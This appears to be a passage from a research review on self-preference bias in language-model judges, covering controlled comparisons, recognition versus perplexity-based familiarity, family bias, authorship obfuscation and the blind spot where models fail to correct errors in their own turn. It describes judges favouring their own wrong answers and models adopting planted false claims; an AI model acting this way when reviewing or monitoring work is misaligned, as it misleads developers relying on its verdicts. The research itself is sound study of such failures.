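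The first row of the table shows what the control does to a seemingly extreme case. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own inferior solutions with an average probability of 54.1%. It voted for other models' wrong solutions to the same problems with a probability of 34.1%, which leaves an excess of 20.0 points. The excess is statistically significant, but it comes from only 20 problems. (The harmful share of 86.2% for the same judge counts firm verdicts and gives all seven opponents equal weight, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

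The results differ by opponent. Against Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong solutions 99.6% of the time and for the stand-ins' wrong solutions 94.7% of the time. It preferred almost any wrong solution to Mistral's correct one, perhaps because Mistral's reasoning was badly written even though its result was right. The harmful share of 100% that Chen, Wei and colleagues reported for this pairing therefore has little to do with whether the wrong solution was Qwen's own. Against GPT-4o, the rates were 40.6% and 17.6%, so more than half of the measured preference remained after subtracting the rate for the stand-ins.

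On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still had a significant excess. In the Qwen2.5 family it rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. The earlier finding that stronger models are more biased toward their own answers when they are wrong still holds, but the bias is much smaller. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that models develop a preference for certain ways of arguing in the later stages of training, and that this preference affects their verdicts.

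For news summaries the effect is reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for the stand-ins' losing summaries more often than for their own, by 18 to 23 points on two datasets. The material came from Panickssery and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments had linked self-preference to self-recognition. The gap may reflect differences in quality rather than a bias of the GPT models against themselves, since the stand-ins for GPT-4 included the newer DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-5, which judged quality, had ranked both GPT-4's summary and the stand-in's below the opponent's, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. The control matches the outcomes of the comparisons, not the quality of the answers. This matters less in mathematics, although some wrong solutions are more convincing than others.

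### What the control removes

Two wrong answers can also be wrong in different ways. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is D, but the judge wrote C and the stand-in wrote B. If the judge works through the question again and arrives at C, it will favour its own answer over D more strongly than it favours the stand-in's over D. This adds to the excess even if the judge is not partial to its own work.

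Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by using only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. On average across MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, three of the eleven judges still had a clear excess: 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. The other eight were slightly below zero. A repeated misconception about the final answer can't fully explain the excess in those three judges, so something about the reasoning or the wording must matter too.

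The excess can also underestimate self-preference. If a judge favours text that reads like its own, and the stand-in writes in a similar way, the control subtracts part of that preference. Stand-ins from the judge's own developer seem most likely to cause this, but excluding them barely changed the results. Models from different developers may still resemble each other.

The control also needs at least one other model that got the same problem wrong, so the analysis excludes errors that only the judge made. A different model would be most likely to catch those errors as critic, so we can learn little from the results about how much a second model would help.

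The 89.6% means that most of the votes for the judge's own bad answers have a cause other than partiality, but those votes still do harm when a developer uses self-critique. If Qwen2.5-72B lost all partiality towards its own solutions, it would, by these figures, still prefer a wrong solution to a correct one about a third of the time on the problems it had failed. Over the 50 combinations, the rate would fall from 38.8% to 34.0%.

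The judge also saw the better answer next to the worse one, an advantage that a self-critic usually lacks. A critic that sees a single patch must find the fault without a comparison. However, the judges in these experiments saw both answers without authorship labels and outside the conversation that had produced them, so the 4.8 points don't include any partiality that comes from an answer's position in an assistant turn.

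### Reasoning before the verdict

In most of these experiments the judge had to give its verdict at once, as a single letter. Chen, Wei and colleagues also let five judges write out their reasoning first. In a third condition they used models that DeepSeek had trained on the long reasoning of its R1 model, starting from models of the same families and sizes. The averages of the harmful shares over the five judges are:

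| Benchmark | Immediate verdict | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

Short reasoning lowered the average on every benchmark. The last column is harder to interpret because the reasoning models judged their own answers, and so made errors on different problems.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, having the judges reason briefly before voting, and called the benefit inconsistent. On MMLU, four of the five judges voted for their own inferior answers more often when they reasoned first, but the excess over the stand-ins fell for all five, for example from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B. On MATH500, the excess fell for two judges and rose for three, with Qwen2.5-14B going from −2.8 to +18.4 points. Over all three benchmarks, the excess fell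 in 11 of 15 cases, which is more favourable to reasoning than their summary suggests. But the runs with reasoning cover far more items (591 instead of 58 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU), so the difference could come from which items were included.

The two studies also differ on MMLU, where the uncorrected rates fell for all five judges in one and rose for four in the other. Part of the reason may be that Chen, Wei and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it reversed when the answers were swapped. Reasoning that made a judge less consistent would then have reduced its harmful share without making its verdicts more accurate.

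The evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference is weaker for open-ended tasks. Yang and colleagues asked four models with a strong self-preference to explain their reasoning before choosing between equally good answers, and in some cases the bias rose slightly. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when the models instead chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those choices decided the winner. Chen, Wang and colleagues found no clear pattern among models trained to reason. Two such models built on Qwen2.5-32B had DBG scores of 4.8% and 0.6%, while the ordinary chat version had 2.6%.

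These results are easier to reconcile if reasoning mainly helps a judge find the right answer. A judge can redo a calculation or trace through a program, and the harmful shares decreased most in mathematics and code. A judge has more trouble working out a fact it doesn't know, and there is no error to find when two answers are equally good. If so, reasoning first is worth the extra computation for a critic of code or mathematics, even if it doesn't reduce partiality.

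### Preference for the model's own family

A developer who wants to avoid self-preference might choose a critic from the same family but of a different size or version. That may not help if judges also favour output from other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study in which judges never score their own output, cites work by Pombal and colleagues from the same year that found this preference when judges scored answers against a list of criteria.

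*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference. Three models answered health questions in three Indian languages. Two of them, Sarvam-M and Qwen3, belong to the same model families as some of the judges. For each question, the researchers calculated how far a judge's score for an answer was above or below that judge's average for the three answers. They then subtracted the same deviation in the human scores, to account for real differences in quality, and the deviation in the other judges' scores. The remainder was at most 0.035 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

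This was a side check on two model families, and the judges' scores on this benchmark had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human scores. Because the judges' scores track quality so poorly, subtracting the human scores does little to correct for quality, and the correction depends mostly on the comparison with the other judges. That comparison would also hide any preference the other judges share. The null result is therefore weak evidence about families in general, and it doesn't show that a critic from the author's family would catch the author's mistakes.

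## Whether judges recognise their own text or find it familiar

Researchers have proposed two explanations for why a judge would favour its own unlabelled answer over an equally good one. The first is recognition, in which the judge detects that it wrote the answer and therefore scores it higher. The second is familiarity, in which the judge gives higher scores to any text it can predict easily, which usually includes its own.

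The two explanations imply different remedies. If judges reward authorship, disguising the author should remove the bias, and so should using a different model as the critic, since it has no text of its own to recognise. If judges reward predictable text, a different model may have the same bias when it also finds the text predictable, which is likely for models in the same family. Using a fresh session of the same model doesn't remove either cause of the bias.

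### Training models to recognise their own summaries

The recognition explanation comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised the same articles. Each model then saw an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and had to pick the one it had written. With a separate prompt, it had to pick the better summary. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probability the model gave to its own summary.

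Without any training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were also right more than half the time, but Llama 2 could only tell its summaries from human ones, not from those of the two GPT models. The task was harder when the models were given a single summary and asked whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 could then distinguish authors to any real degree, and it very rarely said it had written a summary, even when it had.

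The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both exceeded 90% accuracy, and training on one news collection carried over to the other. Across the trained and untrained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition.

Fine-tuning can change a model in many ways, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained copies on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These copies fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference. The researchers took this as evidence against confounding, but it has another possible explanation. Both scores are average probabilities, and recognition training pushed the models' probabilities further from 0.5. If a model already leans towards its own summary on both questions,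 any training with this effect could raise both scores without one causing the other.

The researchers also considered the reverse explanation, that a model claims a summary as its own because the summary is good. They had judges compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals. The fine-tuned models' summaries received an average preference of 0.46, so recognition training had not made the models better writers. But a model asked which summary it wrote might still name the better one. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment by Davidson and colleagues found that models picked the answer they considered best, whoever had written it.

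Results for individual pairs of summaries don't settle whether judges recognise their own text or find it familiar. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that an XSUM summary was its own had a rank correlation of 0.41 with its confidence that the summary was better. After fine-tuning on 500 XSUM articles, the correlation rose to 0.74. For Llama 2, it fell from 0.73 to 0.58, although the model had become much better at recognising its own summaries.

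Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that such experiments can support a causal claim but not prove it. They also had no independent measure of which summary was better. That gap looks more serious now that Roytburg and colleagues have found, on the same material, that the GPT models voted for other models' losing summaries more often than for their own. Even if stronger recognition strengthens self-preference in a trained model, an untrained judge asked only about quality may not assess authorship at all.

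### Whether models know their own writing

A judge can't favour a text for being its own if it can't recognise it, and tests of this ability have had conflicting results. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that this small open model could tell its own text from other models' text on three of four datasets, but it was relying on length, because its texts were often longer. When the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its text from other models' text, but it could still tell its text from human writing.

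The chat version of the model also had some success at recognising its own writing when shown one text at a time. It was right 57.2% of the time on CNN summaries, 61.0% on XSUM and 65.8% on continuations of documents. On a fourth dataset it scored 52.3%, which is no better than chance. The base version, which lacks the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. Ackerman and Panickssery concluded that the chat model had probably learned during that training what its own output looks like.

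They also checked whether the model relied on how predictable each text was. Its answers correlated weakly with predictability, by 0.16 at most and often in the wrong direction. In most cases it would have recognised its own text more reliably by choosing the more predictable one. In this model, then, recognition and familiarity are separate. The model had information about familiarity but made little use of it when asked about authorship. It might still use that information when asked about quality.

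The researchers then looked for a representation of authorship in the model's activations. They took the average difference between its activations on text it correctly labelled as its own and text it correctly labelled as not its own, and used this as a direction. Adding the direction while the model answered made it label any text in the test as its own, and subtracting it made it label any text as not its own. Adding it only to the activations for the text being read also changed the model's answer. A researcher could use the same technique to change whether a judge treats an answer as its own, without editing the answer, and then see whether the judge's quality scores change.

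A broader test gave little evidence that models can recognise their own text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write 100 texts each, then asked every model whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten, their accuracy was close to chance.

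On the longer texts, 97.7% of guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though these families had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude. Models may also recognise their own text more often than their answers show, because they answer cautiously. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without being sure would be unwise.

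Newer models are far better at naming the developer behind a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the author without giving them a list of candidates. On texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 97.8%, Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol only 58.8%.

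The judges rarely named the exact model that wrote a text. Fable 5.2 did so for 10.7% of all texts, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Opus 5.5 did so for about half the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none from the 24 models released in 2026. A model's training data presumably includes a lot of text by its predecessors and little by its contemporaries. Current judges could therefore reward their developer's style, but they would have trouble rewarding only their own.

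Other developers' models can also pick up the style. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this is consistent with reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output. If a Claude judge rewards text that reads like Claude's, it may also reward Kimi K3's, so using a critic from another company doesn't guarantee different preferences.

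In all these tests, the model is asked who wrote the text. A judge normally isn't asked this, and a model's ability to answer the question doesn't show that it identifies the author without being asked.

### Perplexity and the preference for familiar text

Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low if a model gives the words of a text high probability. For a text of $N$ tokens, let $p_i$ be the probability the model gives to the $i$-th token, given everything before it. Then

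$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose a model reviewing the sales function reads "The loop skips the last day" and gives the final four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, treating each word as one token. Their product is 0.04 and the perplexity is 2.2, which means the model was, on average, about as uncertain at each word as if it had 2.2 equally likely options. If "omits" replaces "skips" and has a probability of 0.002, while the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 7.1, though the sentence means the same.

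A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability. A judge that favours low perplexity will therefore favour its own text on average, even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question and vote on two models' answers. They first measured self-preference in eight judges by comparing the judges' choices with the human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight judges.

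They then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and computed how often each judge chose the first answer. Of the six models for which this was possible, five clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. The comparison with people matters because clear, ordinary prose is easy to predict and may also be better.

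To separate familiarity from authorship, Wataoka and colleagues compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. When the difference in perplexity was similar, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. The researchers concluded that the bias stems from perplexity, not authorship.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Of those four judges, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had a marked self-preference. The other two had hardly any for perplexity to explain. The researchers couldn't test GPT-4, by far the most biased judge, because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities they needed. They later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured low-perplexity text more than people did. But the human votes didn't cover any answers by these models, so the researchers couldn't compare how the models judged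 their own text with how they judged other text.

### Preference within a model family

*Who Judges Matters* extended this idea from a model's own text to text from other models in its family. It used judges from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to compare answers from those families, with 9,312 judgments in total. If familiarity causes self-preference, a judge should also favour answers from other models in its family, since models from the same family probably write alike.

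The study compared the support that different judges gave to the same family's answers. Every family received more support from its own judge than from the others. The difference ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. Yi's answers, for example, received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other three. Comparing the Yi judge's support for Yi with its support for other families would have hidden this difference, because Yi wrote the weakest answers.

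The researchers also recorded how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, or perplexities of about 2 and 4.

They then estimated the effect of family on the judges' votes with a statistical model that controlled for quality, length and style. Belonging to the judge's family multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.35. When they also controlled for the difference in predictability, the multiplier dropped to about 1.12. The underlying coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The remaining effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.006).

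*Who Judges Matters* warns against reading the 61% as the share of family preference that familiarity causes. In this type of statistical model, a coefficient can change when another variable enters, even if that variable is not part of the cause. The same training might also teach a family to write in a certain way and to value answers written that way. But predictability over 400 characters is only a rough measure of how familiar a whole answer is, and a better measure might have reduced the family effect further.

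The remaining family effect isn't good evidence for recognition either. No judge had written the answers it compared, and *Know Thyself?* found that even somewhat newer models could hardly identify the author of a text. A judge might still respond to a family style it can't name, but then recognition is hard to distinguish from familiarity. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who picks a critic from the author's family should expect some of the author's bias.

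### Rewriting the answers

Panickssery and colleagues suggested disguising a model's text so that the model could no longer recognise it, then measuring its preference again. Mahbub and Feng (2026) did this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long English passages. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. Judges then compared two of these answers, one correct and one wrong. The researchers were most interested in cases where the judge's own answer was the wrong one.

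In these cases, judges tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. In their main group of five judges, this lowered both recognition and the preference for the wrong answer. They report exact figures for four more judges:

| Judge | Picks the other model's correct answer: before | After | Identifies its own answer: before | After |
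|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The effect is remarkable for a two-word change, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral-Small's results also fit the recognition explanation poorly. It identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, yet preferred them in 73% of the cases where they were wrong. A score so far below 50% might mean that the model can distinguish the answers but mislabels which one is its own. Even so, it can evidently prefer an answer without identifying it as its own.

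Replacing words might lower a judge's preference for its own answer simply by making the answer worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng had thirty annotators compare 500 answers before and after the change, and the annotators found no difference in quality. They also found that judges that had written neither answer reacted much less to the change than judges whose own answer had changed.

These checks make a loss of quality unlikely, but they can't separate recognition from familiarity. A synonym can make a text less predictable as well as harder to recognise, as the example with "skips" and "omits" shows. Familiarity would also explain why the models that wrote the text reacted more strongly than the other judges. Mahbub and Feng chose their method because earlier work on detecting machine-written text had found that small edits change perplexity most for the model that wrote it.

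They then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's words. The judge's self-recognition and its preference for its own wrong answers both increased. If style were the cause, the judge should have lost most of that preference, whether it recognised the style or just found it familiar.

Mahbub and Feng explain this by shared belief. Once the style is the same, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, both when asked which is correct and when asked which it wrote. This fits Roytburg and colleagues' finding that most judges' excess preference vanished when the other wrong answer made the same mistake. Mahbub and Feng's explanation also weakens the 0.63 correlation as evidence for recognition, because a judge that claims to have written whatever it agrees with will appear to recognise the answers it prefers.

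Style still had some effect of its own. In another test, the researchers swapped the reasons, so that the judge saw its own wrong answer defended in the other model's words and the other model's correct answer defended in the judge's words. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct answer. They favoured their own wording even when it supported an answer they had rejected. The other model's reasoning made the weaker judges more likely to keep their original wrong answer.

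The pattern for code was similar. A separate model restyled solutions by two Llama 3 models without changing what the programs did. The judge became better at picking the other model's correct program in eight of 12 combinations of judge and opponent, and stayed the same in four. But recognition didn't always fall when judging improved. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its wrong programs with GPT-3.5's correct ones, its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its self-recognition went from 13.6% to 14.3%. Judging by the percentages, this comparison probably included only about 22 cases, so it is weak evidence that restyling can improve judging without affecting recognition.

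Rewriting can also make a review loop less accurate, because a judge's preference for its own answer is often correct. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases where the judge had been right, the synonyms raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges and lowered it for three. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest judges, lost 2.8 points.

The experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 ready-made sentences from a list of 200 as the elements of a story. The models' tastes were distinct enough that a simple program could correctly identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time. Yet, as the previous section mentioned, the judges had no general preference for their own selections under controls. The paper treats this as evidence against familiarity, because a model's own choices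 should be familiar to it. But someone else had written all the sentences, and the researchers shuffled their order, so a judge's own selection may not have had lower perplexity. The result suggests that a shared taste is not enough to produce self-preference when there is no wrong answer for the judge to agree with.

### Where the explanations disagree

Only one of the experiments tested both explanations on the same judgments. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether an answer met a single criterion, such as whether a program would pass a certain test. For criteria the answers failed, they divided the judge's rate of wrongly approving its own answers by its rate of wrongly approving unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

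GPT-5 wrongly approved its own programs on 38.0% of the tests they failed, and unrelated models' programs on 1.9%, a ratio of 20. Part of this gap arises because a strong model's errors are harder to spot. On tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed, the ratio was still 5.5 when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 when it was Qwen3-235B.

For nine open models, the researchers could also measure perplexity and ask the judges which answers they had written. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be 1 among texts of similar perplexity. On programs in the most predictable quarter it was 1.48, so some self-preference remained. On health questions it was only 1.03, and on an instruction-following test it was 0.94. The less predictable texts included too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable estimate.

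Recognition made a larger difference. For programs, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge recognised its own work and 0.72 when it did not, so judges were stricter with their own unrecognised programs than with other models' programs. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on health questions, and 1.16 and 1.09 on instructions, which are too close to tell apart. Pombal and colleagues take this as support for the recognition explanation. However, a judge that thinks a program is wrong may both reject it and deny having written it. *Know Thyself?* found that models associate quality with certain authors, so the split could reflect what the judge thought of the program rather than whether it recognised the style.

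| Comparison | Recognition predicts | Familiarity predicts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text and others' text of equal perplexity | The judge favours its own | No preference | No clear preference in four of six judges (Wataoka and colleagues); a preference on code, little or none elsewhere (Pombal and colleagues) |
| Own text the judge does not recognise | No preference | The judge still favours it | No preference on code or health questions; unclear on instructions (Pombal and colleagues) |
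| The same text labelled as the judge's or as another model's | The score changes | The score stays the same | The score changes (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*) |
| Another model's text made more predictable, with quality and apparent author unchanged | The score stays the same | The score rises | Not tested separately |

The result for labels shows that a judge can respond to stated authorship, but not that it infers authorship from unlabelled text. Labels don't always strengthen self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model had written each medical answer reduced the bias by about 8%.

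To isolate familiarity, researchers would have to vary how predictable a text is to the judge while keeping its quality and apparent author the same. Mahbub and Feng's rewriting came close, but each change affected both predictability and recognition. Researchers could separate the two by having the author write many versions of an answer, some in unusual wording, and pairing predictable and unpredictable versions with equally good answers by another model. Adding Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship direction while the judge scores these answers would then change which model the judge identifies as the author without changing the wording.

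## Errors that models correct in a user's message but leave in their own

Most of the judges described so far received the answers in a user's message. But a model may fail to correct an error in its own turn that it would correct in a user's message.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign of this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" first and then justified the answer, often with false claims. For instance, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and factored it as 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When asked about such claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%.

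The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these errors. But the new session changed the position of the claim and also reduced a long answer to one simple question. Since the claims were all false, a model that always answered "no" would have caught every one.

### One error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error in either the model's own turn or the user's message. In the published example, the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the wrong answer is "The answer is 3." When the model had to continue its own turn from this answer, it ended the turn without comment. When the answer followed the question in the user's message, the model corrected it in its reply.

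A model gets credit for a correction if its text arrives at the right final answer, which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked. The self-correction blind spot is the share of corrections lost when the error moves from the user's message to the model's turn:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own turn})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

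The blind spot is the fraction of corrections a model loses when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's message. For example, a version of the small model Llama-3.1-8B corrected 55.6% of errors in the user's message and 36.3% in its own turn, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, or about a third. A negative value means that the model corrects itself more often than it corrects the user. If the model corrects neither its own errors nor the user's, the blind spot counts as zero.

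The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the two correction rates are only a few points apart. On the hardest of the three datasets, the original Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% of errors in its own turn, a blind spot of 0.889. On school mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 97.4% and 65.5%, respectively. Its blind spot was smaller, at 0.328, even though its rates differed by 32 percentage points, compared with 16 for Llama.

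The easiest dataset, SCLI5 (short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5"), has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each paired with an answer that is off by one or names the wrong option. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 put a mistake into the worked solution to each, and Gemini checked that it led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems, with solutions containing mistakes that language models actually made, though not necessarily the model under test.

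Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first. The table gives their average accuracy in each condition, including one where the word "Wait" follows the error in the model's own turn.

| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
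| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off, corrected 0.4%. Qwen3-14B can add 1 and 1, so missing knowledge can't explain its result.

Four of the models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and on tracking objects that change hands. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers can't repeat this test on current Claude models because they no longer accept a half-written assistant turn.

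The two versions differ in whether the model has to write an answer, as well as in who made the error. When the error is in the model's own turn, the answer is already complete, and the model can naturally end the turn there. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write something, and it may solve the problem again without examining the user's answer. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the turn. Neither version includes a request for review, so the blind spot measures whether a model corrects errors unprompted. It is also distinct from the inflated ratings that models give their own earlier actions.

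### When the prompt asks for a review

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model didn't correct it unprompted. In every condition, they then told the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong result. In the comparison conditions, an exact copy of the claim also appeared in a user message, in a tool's output, or in a block labelled "memory" in the system message.

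The researchers tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten of the 12, the best placement of the copy significantly raised the share of explicit corrections, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the arithmetic error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 86.7% of cases when the memory block repeated it.

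Repeating the claim also draws the model's attention to it. To test whether this caused the effect, Chen, Su and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points. But the role label didn't account for the whole effect either. In arithmetic, the memory block raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate by 53.3 points, while enclosing the copy in neutral tags with no role raised it by 23.3.

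These rates measure how often the models named the error. Final answers changed by at most 17 points, which could be chance with 30 problems. The models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but don't treat a piece of their own reasoning as something they can single out and reject. A retry loop that passes criticism back to the model that wrote the answer needs that criticism to name the error, so the effect would matter there even if it left the final answers unchanged.

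Another result in the same paper suggests that a claim's position can also affect the final answer. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved, it adopted a planted false claim 83.3% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. This gap is hard to reconcile with the small changes in the main experiment, though the problems were selected differently. Adding one sentence that told the model to trust the memory block without checking raised its adoption of outside claims from 3.3% to 70%.

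### Correction phrases in the training data

Tsui looked for the cause in the example answers developers use to train a raw language model to be an assistant. People who write these answers usually remove their mistakes first, so few examples contain an error followed by a correction. In five widely used collections, the median answer contained no phrases like "wait", "hold on" or "however", and the 95th percentile was only one. In two collections of text by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170, partly because these texts are much longer than ordinary answers.

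To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning texts of the second kind. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, from an average of about 0.90 to 0.22. The model improved on mathematics even though more than 98% of the texts were about other subjects, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

The figures of 55.6% and 36.3% in the worked example come from this fine-tuned model on GSM8K-SC. Before fine-tuning, it corrected 65.2% of errors in the user's message and 1.9% of those in its own turn. The model became far better at correcting itself but somewhat worse at correcting the user, and both changes reduced its measured blind spot. If it had still corrected 65.2% of the user's errors, its blind spot would be 0.44 instead of 0.35.

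Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had a small or negative blind spot. A 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 reasoning texts corrected 91.6% of the GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn and 88.9% in the user's message. Over the three datasets, Qwen3-14B corrected an average of 11.7% of errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. Both modes use the same weights, so the low rate with reasoning off doesn't mean the model lacked the ability to correct the errors.

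*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that the habit of writing "wait" comes from training data. In the open model OLMo-3, the word was almost absent after the first stage of training, then appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after a stage whose data included reasoning texts. Of 14 models that hardly used the word before developers fine-tuned them on reasoning texts, 13 picked up the habit.

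In the same study, Kou and colleagues caution against treating the phrases as a measure of self-correction, because a model can reconsider a step without announcing it. Developers had used reinforcement learning to train 18 models that almost never wrote "wait", rewarding them for correct final answers. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote the word.

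### Shifting the speaker's role inside the model

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. These words may work by making the model process its own text as if someone else had written it.

Tsui tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a technique like the one Ackerman and Panickssery used for authorship. For each item $i$, let $h_{\text{own}}^{(i)}$ be the model's activations at the last token of the error when the error stands in its own turn, and $h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}$ the activations when it stands in the user's message. The average difference over $N$ items is

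$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\text{own}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}\right)$$

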